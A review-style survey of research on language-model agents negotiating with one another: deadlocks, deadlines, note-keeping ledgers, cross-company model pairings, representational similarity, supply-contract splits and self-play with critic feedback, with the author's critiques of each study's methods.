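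Instructions about how to talk gave mixed results in the shared-pool game. Yao, Zou and Hawkins told Qwen and Sonnet to begin each high-conflict round by describing their projects. Clashes fell from 28.7 to 17.5 per cent, and the share of rounds with the best joint result rose from 20.7 to 28.8 per cent. Telling them instead to reason about their partner's goals lowered that share to 16.3 per cent. When the agents came to buy, neither instruction reminded them of the quantities they had just agreed on.

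## How bargaining ends in lasting disagreement

After a clash in the shared-pool game, the agents get a fresh pool in the next round. But many negotiations offer only one deal, and agents that miss it may gain nothing. Agents fail to reach a deal in three main ways. Their demands can keep adding up to more than is available. Their offers can converge too slowly to meet before the deadline. Or concessions can get lost, because an agent forgets them or sends them in a form that the program running the negotiation cannot read.

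### Demands that keep clashing

In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two agents bargain over how to divide a road between self-driving and human-driven cars. Both agents ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. In each round, one agent claims a share, and the other sees that claim before making its own. If both claims fit on the road, each side gets its claim. Otherwise they try again, for up to five rounds, and every extra round takes 10 per cent off the value of the final share. After a fifth failure, the program divides the road in proportion to traffic.

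In one negotiation, the self-driving side made up 78 per cent of the traffic, and both agents had instructions to get as much of the road as possible.

| Round | Self-driving cars claim | Human drivers claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 30% | 115% |
| 2 | 80% | 35% | 115% |
| 3 | 75% | 40% | 115% |
| 4 | 70% | 45% | 115% |
| 5 | 65% | 50% | 115% |

Whenever one side lowered its demand by 5 points, the other raised its own by 5, so they were no closer to agreement in round five than in round one.

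The human drivers' agent moved second and could have settled in any round by claiming what was left. After the discount, the remainder was worth 15 points in round one and 23 in round five, so the agent had gained by waiting. But in round five it claimed 50 per cent of the road instead of the 35 per cent that was left. The fallback gave it 22 per cent, worth less after the discount than the 15 points available in round one. The self-driving side got 78 per cent, more than the 65 per cent it had just asked for.

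The agents' instructions strongly affected how often they agreed. In one set of 135 negotiations between two aggressive agents, 43 ended in agreement. When Zhou and colleagues told both agents to seek a fair division, 134 of 135 negotiations ended in agreement, although 36 of those agreements left at least a fifth of the road unclaimed. Aggressive agents agreed least often when traffic was equal, in only one of 15 negotiations, even though an equal split was both the obvious answer and the fallback.

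In a companion paper, *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) looked for escalation, in which one agent pushes or dismisses the other, which responds by raising its claim. They found it in all 330 failed negotiations and in 2.7 per cent of the 750 successful ones. This comparison exaggerates the link between escalation and failure, because agents that fail to agree have five rounds in which to escalate. Agents that agree in round one have no chance to escalate, since neither has an earlier claim to raise.

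### Offers that run out of time

Two agents can also run out of time while moving steadily towards a deal. Suppose they divide 100 tokens by alternating offers, and each starts by asking for 80 and lowers its demand by 5 with each new offer. They would meet at 50/50 after seven offers each. If the talks stop after ten messages, both are still asking for 60 and neither gets anything. More time would have let these agents agree, but it would not have helped the road agents if they had kept to their pattern.

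Whether a deadline is set in messages or in seconds can affect agreement more than how much room it leaves for negotiation. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest negotiate a job offer covering salary, start date and other terms. With a limit of five to nine messages, 98 to 100 per cent of pairs reached a deal. With a limit of 240, 300 or 360 seconds, stated once at the start, only 12 of 300 pairs did. For each message, the program deducted the time it would take to say aloud, about 37 seconds for one of average length. The timed conversations still averaged 6.7 messages, more than the five that were enough for nearly all pairs under the strictest message limit.

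Showing the seconds remaining at every turn raised the total to 97 deals out of 300. The offers were worth about the same as before, but agents accepted 4.5 per cent of them instead of 0.6 per cent. A repeated warning to act urgently, with no number in it, worked even better than the countdown. So the agents could respond to time pressure, but they rarely did when they had only read the limit several messages earlier.

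Reasoning can make this problem worse by using up the available time. Qwen3-8B reached agreement in 31.3 per cent of its timed negotiations without reasoning, but in none with reasoning on, when it generated about 2,500 reasoning tokens per message.

### Concessions that go missing

An agent may fail to act on a concession because it has lost track of it. In Yao, Zou and Hawkins's game, for example, Qwen agreed to take six stone and then claimed all ten. Showing agents only part of the history can have a similar effect. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) had five agents take turns negotiating a regulation for up to 15 turns, and each prompt showed only the last five turns. A concession made on turn 2 would therefore be missing from the prompts from turn 8 onward.

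A concession can also go unrecorded because of its format. On each turn an agent chooses one of five labels (support, oppose, concede, counter or exit) and adds a short explanation. If the program cannot read the label, it records "oppose".

A fixed rule then classifies the ending from the last ten turns:

- If any party exits, the talks have broken down.
- If at least 80 per cent of the moves are support or concessions, and so is every move in the latest full round, the ending is a consensus.
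- If at least 30 per cent of the moves are concessions, and they come from at least two parties, it is a compromise.
- Otherwise the authority, one of the five parties, decides the open issues, and the run counts as ending without agreement.

Talks with three concessions and seven counters therefore count as a compromise if two parties conceded. If the program cannot read one of those concessions, only two remain, and the same talks count as a failure.

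Technical faults can look like complete disagreement. In Andric's first batch of electricity negotiations with GPT-5.2, every turn returned an error, so every move was recorded as "oppose". Andric discarded the batch and ran it again.

### What the ledger changed

Two of Andric's three scenarios concern limits on trading by banks, and the third concerns emergency electricity cuts. In the ledger condition, each agent also keeps private notes under five headings: its own concessions, the others' concessions, the state of the talks, its assessment of its opponents, and the open issues. The agent rewrites these notes before every move. Andric ran 15 negotiations for each model in each scenario and condition. The table shows how many ended in compromise or consensus.

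| Model | No notes | Provider's reasoning on | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 of 45 | no reasoning mode | 32 of 45 |
| Total | 1 of 180 | 0 of 135 | 141 of 180 |

The three models with a reasoning mode reached negotiated endings in 109 of 135 runs with the ledger and in none with reasoning. However, when Andric gave DeepSeek's reasoning runs a larger output allowance, two of 45 reached agreement.

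Of the 141 negotiated endings, 136 were classified as compromises. The rule for this classification counts concessions without comparing the terms the parties accepted, so some of the 136 may not have been complete deals.

Gemini reached no agreements with free-form private notes or with three other five-part notebooks, which covered matters such as the negotiating process and the form of messages. It still reached a compromise in all ten runs with a version of the ledger that avoided the word "concessions".

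Andric also tested whether agents had to write the record themselves. In 15 runs, the program gave Gemini a summary of each party's concessions and the number of turns left. Gemini countered on all 225 turns, and Andric concludes that reading such a record is not enough. But nobody ever conceded, so the summary never contained a concession. The test shows that an empty record does not start a negotiation, and leaves open whether agents would build on concessions already made.

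### Why more reasoning did not help

With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 countered on every turn of all 45 runs. DeepSeek's moves varied much more. In the electricity scenario, parties softened their positions in 14 of 15 runs, and no two runs followed the same sequence of moves. Yet the 225 turns included only 41 moves of support and eight concessions. Andric read the closing turns and found that every run still contained a central demand that another party had rejected.

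According to Andric, the agents keep making counter-offers until time runs out because a counter-offer is easy to defend on any single turn. Results from simple programs playing the same roles support this. Programs that became more likely to concede as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs, while programs that conceded mainly after someone else had done so never reached agreement. Reasoning about each move separately does not help if every party is waiting for another to concede first.

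The agents may also have had a good reason to hold out. They read in every prompt that the authority would settle open issues "based on positions taken", which suggests a party might lose by softening its position. The scenarios assign no payoffs, so nobody can calculate whether a compromise was worth more than the authority's decision. The programs that concede over time show that agreement was possible, but not that it was in each party's interest. Researchers cannot use the models' reasoning to tell which explanation is right, because the providers hide it.

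### Deadlock between two companies' models

*Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (Lee, 2026) studies agents from different organisations that try to save money by writing in shorthand. In each dialogue, a buyer and a seller negotiate five terms of a software purchase, which can be combined in 1,440 ways. Either side can accept an offer or propose declaring an impasse, and every message restates how many turns remain. In a third of the planned dialogues, no combination is acceptable to both sides, so an impasse is the correct result.

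GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning off, almost never reached a deal.

| How they wrote | Deal | Impasse | Out of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 0.8% | 55.1% | 44.1% |
| Shorthand they negotiated first | 6.7% | 78.5% | 14.8% |
| Shorthand supplied by Lee | 0% | 82.1% | 17.9% |

The pair agreed on a shorthand in 121 of 135 dialogues but agreed on a purchase in only nine. Many of the impasses were mistakes. With the supplied shorthand, the pair declared an impasse in 61 of the 75 dialogues where an acceptable deal existed.

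Given the same shorthand, two copies of GPT-5.4 nano instead ran out of turns in 106 of 119 dialogues and seldom declared an impasse.

It might seem that agents deadlock because they cannot write the shorthand correctly. Across all pairs, dialogues in which one side usually broke the format ended in impasse 74 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent of those in which both sides followed it closely. But most of the badly formatted dialogues came from a single pair, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.7 Flash, and that pair supplied none of the well-formatted ones. Splitting the figures by pair removes the apparent pattern:

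| Format | Pair | Ended in impasse |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly broken by one side | Mainly Haiku and Qwen | 53 of 72 (74%) |
| Followed closely | GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini | 89 of 109 (82%) |
| Followed closely | GPT-5.4 nano and its copy | 4 of 103 (4%) |

Of the two pairs with good formatting on both sides, Nano and Gemini deadlocked in 82 per cent of dialogues and the other pair in 4 per cent. Nano and Gemini also deadlocked more often than the dialogues with broken formatting did. Bad formatting may have hurt Haiku and Qwen, but Lee's data cannot separate its effect from that of the models.

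The comparison also does not show that pairing models from different companies causes deadlock. Replacing one copy of nano with Gemini changes one of the models as well as the mix of companies. Gemini may simply be quicker to propose an impasse, and Lee did not test two copies of Gemini together, which could have shown this.

### Settings where nearly everyone agrees

Other agents settle almost every time, and those in contract bargaining reach agreement 98.9 per cent of the time. The settings differ in several ways at once. Sarker and colleagues' game with a hidden saboteur is the closest contrast to Andric's, because it also has five parties and several issues. The figures below for Sarker and colleagues' game come from agents without trust scores.

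| Setting | Parties | Deadline | What makes a deal | Information about progress | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal, message limit | 2 | 5–9 messages | One side accepts an offer | Whole conversation | 98–100% |
| Sehgal, time limit | 2 | 240–360 seconds | One side accepts an offer | Whole conversation, but no clock | 4% |
| Zhou, fair agents | 2 | 5 rounds | Claims fit | All public claims | 99% |
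| Zhou, aggressive agents | 2 | 5 rounds | Claims fit | All public claims | 32% |
| Lee, nano and Gemini in English | 2 | Turn limit | Both sides accept | Turns remaining | 0.8% |
| Sarker | 5 | Round limit | Four of five back a complete proposal | Recent rounds | 41.5–99.5% |
| Andric, no notes | 5 | 15 turns | Enough concessions or support | Last five turns | 0.6% |
| Andric, ledger | 5 | 15 turns | Enough concessions or support | Last five turns and own notes | 78% |

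The number of parties alone cannot explain the gap. Lee's two-party talks nearly always failed, while five copies of GPT-5.4 Mini in Sarker and colleagues' game reached a deal at least 95 per cent of the time. None of these studies varied the number of parties while keeping the rest of the game the same.

Researchers have tested three of the other differences within a single game. Sehgal and colleagues changed the form of the deadline, Zhou and colleagues changed the agents' aims, and Andric added the ledger. Each of these changed the agreement rate by at least 45 percentage points.

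The rule for making a deal is a plausible explanation, but none of these studies has tested it. Sarker and colleagues' agents vote on a proposal that settles every issue, and the talks end as soon as four of the five support it. Andric's agents never have to accept or reject a complete package. Running Andric's scenarios with such a vote would show how much the rule matters. It would also help to tell the agents what each party gets if the talks fail, as the prompts in Sehgal's and Sarker's games do.

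Agents that agree often can still make bad deals. Sarker and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning agreed in 99.5 per cent of games, but they count 67.8 per cent as invalid because a party accepted less than it would have got without a deal. With reasoning, the agreement rate fell to 95.5 per cent and the invalid rate to 14.7 per cent. Grok 4.1 Fast's agreement rate also fell with reasoning, from 66.5 to 41.5 per cent, but the model stopped accepting invalid deals.

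### Disagreement over separate rounds

None of these studies shows disagreement becoming a stable pattern between the same two agents over separate rounds. The road, job-offer, regulation and software negotiations each start with no history, so they show how agents get stuck within one long negotiation but not whether failing once makes a pair more likely to fail the next time. Sarker and colleagues' agents meet repeatedly, but in groups of five. Deadlock during reinforcement learning is also a different case, because training changes the model between games.

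The shared-pool game comes closer to showing lasting disagreement. Under strong conflict, silent copies clashed in 78.2 per cent of rounds. If their games also lasted four rounds, the players in at least one in eight must have clashed every time. But Yao, Zou and Hawkins simulated changing partners in part of their experiment, and four rounds are too few to tell a settled expectation from repeated bad guesses. Pairs that could talk rarely repeated their purchases after a clash, but they may still have clashed again over different purchases, as the road agents did.

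The mutual defection in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* is only a loose parallel to lasting disagreement in bargaining. Defecting is the best reply to a defector, but a player facing a steady demand of 60 does better by conceding.

Affonso's ten-round demand games are well suited to finding lasting clashes. A pair that clashed in every round would average more than 50 tokens per demand. Since no model averaged more than 51 in cross-play, such pairs cannot have been typical, but the averages don't rule out a few. Researchers could use the released choices to check whether a clash in one round made another more likely in the next.

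## Bargaining between different model families

When two companies send agents from different developers to bargain, the models may open with different demands and react differently to greed. The effect on their results depends on the game. In a five-round demand game, models that process text in similar ways earned more together than dissimilar ones. In negotiations over supply contracts, the leading models of three companies always reached agreement, but the split depended heavily on which model bought and which sold.

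### Dividing a dollar

Potter and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models from eight families, including Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. They paired each model with every other model and with a copy of itself, making 276 pairs. Each pair played the demand game over a dollar at least four times, with five rounds per game. After every round, each model read its partner's demand and explanation. In the prompt, the researchers told the models to maximise their own money and did not mention how many rounds there would be.

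In one of these games, Phi-3 Medium first demanded 40 cents and Gemma 3 1B demanded 50, which left 10 cents unclaimed. Phi-3 Medium then raised its demand to 45. Both demands could have been met if Gemma had stayed at 50, but it demanded 75, and both models got nothing.

### Measuring how similar two models are

The researchers measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' activations, the numbers each model computes internally as it reads a text. Both models read the same probe texts, such as 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, and the researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each text.

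Two models may have different numbers of activations, so there is no direct way to match them up. CKA instead tests whether the models treat the same texts as alike. For one layer of the first model, subtract each activation's average over all the texts. Then, for texts i and j, multiply the matching activations and add up the products to get K(i, j), which is large when the model represents the two texts in a similar way. The same steps give L(i, j) for a layer of the second model. The score is

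CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of texts. Suppose there are four texts and each layer has only one activation. If both models give texts 1 and 2 a value of 1 and texts 3 and 4 a value of −1, CKA is 1. It would still be 1 if the second model's values were ten times larger. If the second model instead groups text 1 with text 3 and text 2 with text 4, CKA is 0.

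Potter and colleagues calculated this score for every layer of one model against every layer of the other and took the average. A model's early layers differ from its late ones, so even two copies of the same model score below 1. The scores on Wikipedia texts ranged from 0.106 to 0.92, with the highest for Phi-4 paired with its copy. Models from the same family tended to be more similar, but a shared family name is a poor substitute for measuring similarity, because the lowest score was between Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B.

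### What similar pairs earned

Some models earn more than others with any partner. To allow for this, the researchers fitted a regression of the form

earnings = α + β × CKA + u + v + error

Earnings are one player's total over five rounds, and u and v are adjustments for the two models in the pair. The coefficient β is the predicted difference in earnings between a similarity of 0 and a similarity of 1.

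| Probe texts | Increase in earnings per unit of CKA |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 29.9% |
| Competition mathematics | 16.2% |
| School mathematics | 15.3% |
| Questions that test truthfulness | 13.7% |

All four effects are statistically significant, but no two pairs in the experiment differ by a full unit of CKA. With the Wikipedia texts, α is $1.47 and β is $0.44, so predicted earnings rise from about $1.52 for the least similar pair to $1.88 for the most similar, an increase of 24 per cent. Equal splits in all five rounds would have paid each player $2.50, so predicted efficiency rises from about 61 to 75 per cent.

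The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers combine the layers. In a second version they compared each layer only with its closest match in the other model, which gives every pair of copies a score of 1. The predicted increase from the least to the most similar pair is then about 13 per cent.

Similarity might matter only because the most similar pairs are often copies of the same model. Potter and colleagues checked this with a regression that also included whether the models were identical, came from the same family, differed in size or shared a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces for the model. Similarity remained the strongest of the five predictors, but going from the lowest similarity score to the highest improved results by only 0.06 standard deviations. The regression pooled the dollar game with three others, so it doesn't show whether similarity still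 matters in the dollar game after accounting for copies.

### The gap between demands is the wrong control

The researchers tested a simpler explanation, that similar models make similar demands, by adding the gap between the two demands to the regression. The gap had no significant effect and the coefficient on similarity stayed at about 0.44, so they concluded that similar behaviour does not drive the result.

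Payment in this game depends on the sum of the demands, however, and the gap contains almost no information about the sum.

| Demands (cents) | Gap | Sum | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 35/35 | 0 | 70 | 35 |
| 60/60 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| 60/40 | 20 | 100 | 50 |
| 60/50 | 10 | 110 | 0 |

A pair with a gap of zero can earn anything from nothing to the maximum, so the gap would probably have had little effect on earnings even if the models' demands explained the whole advantage of similar pairs.

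Only the demands affect the payments, so similar models can earn more only by making incompatible demands less often or by leaving less money unclaimed. The adjustments u and v cannot capture this because they are fixed for each model, while a model's earnings depend on its partner's demand. For example, a model that always asks for 60 cents earns 60 with a partner that asks for 40 and nothing with a partner that asks for 50.

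The study's fourth game supports this criticism. Two players each try to name two thirds of the average of their numbers, so a large gap between the numbers directly lowers their scores. When the researchers added the gap to that regression, the gap had a strong effect and similarity was no longer significant.

Knowing when similar pairs gain their advantage would be more useful. In round one, neither model has seen how its partner bargains, so any advantage must come from opening demands that happen to be compatible. If the advantage grew in later rounds, similar models would also be better at adjusting to each other. The data released by Potter and colleagues should be enough to distinguish these two explanations.

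The researchers suspect that the models' understanding of words contributes to the effect, because earnings were most strongly linked to similarity in the early layers. That is plausible in the dollar game, where each model reads its partner's explanation after every round and can look for hints about the next demand. The effect was also much larger in a game where one model guesses a word from the other's clue. But they did not run the dollar game with the explanations hidden, so the finding may not hold for games like Affonso's, where agents see only numbers.

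### When a different partner is better

In Yao, Zou and Hawkins's shared-pool game, by contrast, pairs of different models averaged 72.5 per cent efficiency under strong conflict, while pairs of the same model averaged 62.9 per cent. Each of the three models appears equally often in both averages, so the difference is not simply due to which models took part.

Players can split a dollar equally without wasting any of it, so two models that both ask for 50 share the full amount. But in the shared pool under strong conflict, the best joint result may be lopsided, and two agents that tend to make the same choices are likely to clash by claiming the same material.

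A small change to the demand game produces the same reversal. Suppose the only possible demands are 40 and 60. Two copies that each ask for 60 with probability p, independently of each other, reach an average efficiency of

80 + 40p − 120p² per cent

In a simple bargaining game, two players divide 100 points by each asking for 60 or 40, and both get nothing if their requests total more than 100. If two copies of one model each independently ask for 60 with probability p and otherwise ask for 40, they collect the most on average when p is 1/6, about 83 per cent of the points. A model that always asks for 60 and a different model that always asks for 40 collect all the points. If players may also ask for 50, two copies that always do so collect all the points too.

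Other differences between the studies could contribute to the different results. In the shared-pool game the agents talk before they choose, while in the dollar game they read each other's explanations afterwards. The shared-pool experiment also used only three models, and two of them are closed, so outsiders cannot calculate their CKA. If the same open models played both games, researchers could check whether similarity helps in one and hurts in the other.

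### Deals within one company's series

In a price negotiation, either side can refuse an offer and wait for a better one, so a mismatch need not prevent a deal. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) had models haggle over goods such as cameras and drones. They mainly wanted to improve buyers through feedback, but their results with ordinary prompting also allow a comparison between model series. The seller always opens above the most the buyer is willing to pay, and either side can walk away. Depending on the market, the buyer is offered a single item or can choose among several.

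The table shows how often four buyer models, two from Google and two from OpenAI, reached a deal with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the seller. All four buyers are now old models.

| Buyer | One item | Several items |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.0% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.2% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 96.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.9% | 82.8% |

The results only partly fit the idea that models deal more easily within their own series. Both Gemini buyers made more deals than the other buyers when several items were for sale, though only slightly more than GPT-4o mini. With one item, GPT-3.5 Turbo made more deals than either of them.

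Oh and colleagues also tested newer buyers against a DeepSeek V3.2 seller. With several items for sale, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a copy of the seller all reached a deal almost every time. OpenAI's two open models did so less often, gpt-oss-120b in 86.4 per cent of negotiations and gpt-oss-20b in 65.3 per cent. On these figures, sharing a series is neither necessary nor sufficient for two models to deal reliably.

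Comparing buyers against a single seller also leaves unclear whether GPT-3.5 Turbo accepts poor prices from any seller or from Gemini sellers in particular. To find out, each buyer would have to bargain with sellers from several series.

### Supply contracts between three companies' models

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* comes closer to such a design. It covers 9,840 negotiations by nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, the developer of Qwen. A buyer and a seller negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs the seller $30 to make, and the buyer resells it for $60 if a customer wants it. Average demand is either 80 units or 40, and only the buyer knows which. They take turns making offers, with messages attached, for up to ten rounds. If they don't reach an agreement, both get nothing.

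When average demand is 80, the best order is 80 units. Demand varies, so the buyer can expect to sell about 76 of them, for $4,561. Making all 80 costs $2,400, which leaves about $2,161 for the two sides to share. At a price of $40 a unit, the seller earns $800 and the buyer $1,361, or 63 per cent of the total.

Each further round of bargaining also reduces the value of the profit, by a tenth if the discount factor is 0.9. The two sides can have different discount factors, and each agent's prompt includes both.

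Of the 2,160 self-play negotiations in the main set, 98.9 per cent ended in agreement. When the three companies' flagship models negotiated with one another, all 1,440 negotiations ended in agreement. Pairing models from different companies is therefore not enough to produce the deadlock that Lee found between GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The higher agreement rate does not show that such pairing helps, though, because the flagships also agreed every time with their own copies.

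Agents can agree often and still make poor deals. In self-play, they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium the researchers calculated. They lost about a third of the possible discounted value, mainly because of this delay. In 6.5 per cent of agreements, one side accepted a contract on which it could expect to lose money. Most of these agreements involved GPT-4o mini or Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models in the experiment that do not reason before answering.

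### Who gets the larger share

In self-play, buyers received an average of 40 per cent of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Qwen. Among the Qwen models, the buyers' share was 53 per cent with Qwen2.5-14B, 67 per cent with Qwen3-32B and 91 per cent with Qwen3-Max.

In self-play, Qwen3-Max was both buyer and seller, so the buyer's 91 per cent share could come from a demanding buyer, a soft seller or both. Negotiations with other models help to separate these possibilities. The table gives the buyer's share for each combination of flagship models, all since superseded.

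| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini 3 Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

Against every model, Qwen3-Max gave up a larger share than any other seller and won a larger share than any other buyer.

Qwen3-Max got a larger share than Gemini 3 Pro against each seller separately. The researchers rank Gemini as the strongest buyer against other companies' models because it averaged 66.7 per cent and Qwen3-Max about 60, but these averages involve different sellers. Gemini's includes its talks with Qwen3-Max, the easiest seller, while Qwen3-Max's excludes them because it could meet that seller only in self-play.

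When two companies' models swapped roles, the buyer's share changed by 7 to 18 percentage points. Between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for example, the buyer's share was 54.3 per cent when Gemini bought and 43.0 per cent when GPT-5.2 bought, so Gemini took more than half in either role.

These figures understate how much the choice of model matters, because swapping roles changes both the buyer and the seller. When GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max swap, the new seller is less soft but the new buyer is more demanding, so the two changes largely cancel out. When only the seller changes, the buyer's share varies by 25 to 32 points.

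The models also bargained in different ways. Gemini 3 Pro tended to open by claiming 82 to 92 per cent of the profit. GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and covering costs. Qwen3-Max, as a seller, mostly added a margin to its costs. Its talks with the other two models ended after 2.2 to 2.4 rounds when it was selling and took more than four rounds when it was buying.

Within OpenAI's series, the stronger model did better in both roles. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 selling to GPT-5 mini, which earned $680 as the seller. GPT-5.2 earned more partly by holding out longer, with an average of 2.46 rounds against 2.03. Qwen3-Max's results as a seller show that general ability predicts bargaining success less well across companies.

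### The effect of patience

In theory, the side that loses less from delay should get more. Suppose the buyer's discount factor is b and the seller's is s, and the talks have no time limit. If the buyer makes the first offer, it should get

(1 − s) / (1 − bs)

of the profit. This becomes 1/(1 + δ) when both factors equal δ, as in the simple alternating-offers game. With factors of 0.9 for the buyer and 0.4 for the seller, the buyer should get about 94 per cent. With the factors reversed, it should get about 16 per cent.

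The researchers' own equilibrium also allows for the buyer's private information and for negotiations where the seller goes first. The models moved in the direction it predicts, but not nearly as far.

| Discount factors (buyer/seller) | Buyer's share in equilibrium | With copies | With another company's flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9/0.4 | 91% | 71% | 81% |
| 0.4/0.9 | 13% | 40% | 46% |

The study describes patience as the strongest influence on the split, accounting for 90 per cent of the explained variation in self-play. However, the four factors in that calculation (patience, the type of buyer, who proposes first and the model's general ability) together explain only 15 per cent of the total variation. The calculation leaves out the company that made the model, although average buyer shares in self-play varied about as much across the three companies (40 to 70 per cent) as across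 the patience settings (40 to 71 per cent).

A firm can also give its agent a discount factor that does not match the true cost of delay. When waiting cost 10 per cent a round, five of the nine models earned more as buyers if the prompt stated a lower factor, which made them appear less patient. GPT-5 mini earned about $234 more with a stated factor of 0.7 than with the true factor of 0.9. This contradicts the theory, in which appearing impatient leads to a worse offer. As sellers, all nine models did best on average with the true factor.

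The differences between companies do not depend on the discount factors. The researchers removed every mention of discounting from some prompts and compared the results with games in which both factors were 0.9. Without those mentions, the average negotiation grew from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds, but buyers still got the most with Qwen and the least with OpenAI's models.

### Bargaining without messages

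The researchers repeated the 2,160 self-play negotiations without messages to test whether the companies' models differ mainly in how they argue. The agents could only propose quantities and payments, and accept or reject offers.

| Measure | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 98.9% | 96.4% |
| Average rounds | 2.98 | 3.15 |
| Efficiency, before discounting | 95.4% | 92.8% |

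The differences between companies persisted without free text, so they cannot come from the messages alone. The buyer's share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent with GPT-5 mini, and results with GPT-4o mini also shifted in buyers' favour. Results with Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro shifted in sellers' favour, while the other five models showed no detectable shift. A platform that bans free text would therefore help buyers or sellers depending on the model they use.

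Silence did far less damage here than in the shared-pool game, where silent agents had to guess each other's claims. The rules explain much of this difference, because an agent reveals a good deal about what it wants by naming a quantity and a price, and its partner can refuse the offer without ending the negotiation.

### Choosing which model to send

Firms that know how the models fare against one another can treat the choice of model as a game of its own, called a meta-game. Each firm picks a model, and its payoff is the average profit that model earns against the other firm's model. In equilibrium, neither firm could earn more by switching models, but the models' offers need not form an equilibrium of the negotiation itself.

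The profits published in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* are enough for a small worked example. Each cell gives the buyer's average profit and then the seller's, before discounting.

| Buyer's model | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini 3 Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $607 / $926 | $691 / $843 | $972 / $467 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $845 / $711 | $836 / $721 | $1,158 / $315 |
| Qwen3-Max | $918 / $616 | $957 / $587 | $1,405 / $131 |

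A firm that knows it will be buying should send Qwen3-Max, which earns the most against each of the three sellers. The selling firm should then send GPT-5.2, which earns $616 from Qwen3-Max, more than any other seller does. This pairing is the only equilibrium. The seller's choice is close, since Gemini 3 Pro would have earned only $29 less.

The buyer's choice of model is also less clear-cut when delay reduces earnings, because Qwen3-Max takes longer to close deals. If each round costs 10 per cent and every negotiation lasts the average number of rounds for its pair, Qwen3-Max's advantage over Gemini 3 Pro against a GPT-5.2 seller shrinks from $74 to about $30. Against a Gemini seller, the two buyers earn about the same.

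The best choice changes again if each firm must use one model for both roles, buying half the time and selling half the time. Gemini 3 Pro then earns the most before discounting, whichever model the other firm picks, so both firms should choose it. It averages $844 against GPT-5.2, $778 against its own copy and $873 against Qwen3-Max. This advantage is barely visible in self-play, where GPT-5.2 averages $767 per side, Gemini 3 Pro $778 and Qwen3-Max $768.

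## Self-play with advice from a model critic

A company that has picked a model can still try to make it bargain better. One cheap method is to let it practise and have another model comment on each game. Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, with a buyer and a seller haggling over a balloon.

The seller always opens at $20 and the buyer always replies with $10, so a deal should fall somewhere in between. When the talks end, a critic running on the same model as one of the players reads the transcript and writes three suggestions for that player. The player then starts a new game with its old transcripts and all the advice so far in its prompt. Its rival is always GPT-3.5 Turbo and starts each game with no memory of earlier ones.

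The loop changes only the player's prompt, not its weights. Only the player has a history of earlier games, so the rival cannot retaliate for past greed. The rival runs on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so despite the term "self-play" in the paper's title, the player faces a copy of itself only when it uses the same model.

### What the advice changed

The models date from 2023 and are all obsolete. Cohere's command model could not follow the rules. As a seller, it turned down $10 and then offered to accept $8. AI21's Jurassic-2 could bargain but repeated its old strategy whatever the critic wrote. Claude Instant improved for one round at most. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 1.3 and GPT-4 could improve over several rounds, GPT-4 most reliably.

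The table gives average selling prices from 500 games. For the last column, the researchers wrote ten tips in advance and gave the seller three of them at random.

| Seller | Before advice | With the critic's advice | With random tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $16.26 | $17.03 | $16.83 |
| Claude Instant | $14.74 | $15.98 | $16.33 |
| Claude 1.3 | $15.40 | $16.98 | $16.89 |

The random tips were chosen without regard to the transcript, yet they worked about as well as the critic's. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from generic haggling advice, or from playing again with the last price to beat. Fu and colleagues could have separated these two explanations by testing a player that saw its old transcript without any advice, but they did not run that test.

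Buyers were harder to improve than sellers. With advice, the two weaker models paid at most $0.50 less, Claude 1.3 paid $1.20 less, and GPT-4 paid $3.00 less. Some of the advice suited people better than chatbots. For example, one buyer that was told to use the power of silence wrote the word "pause" and then agreed to pay $13.

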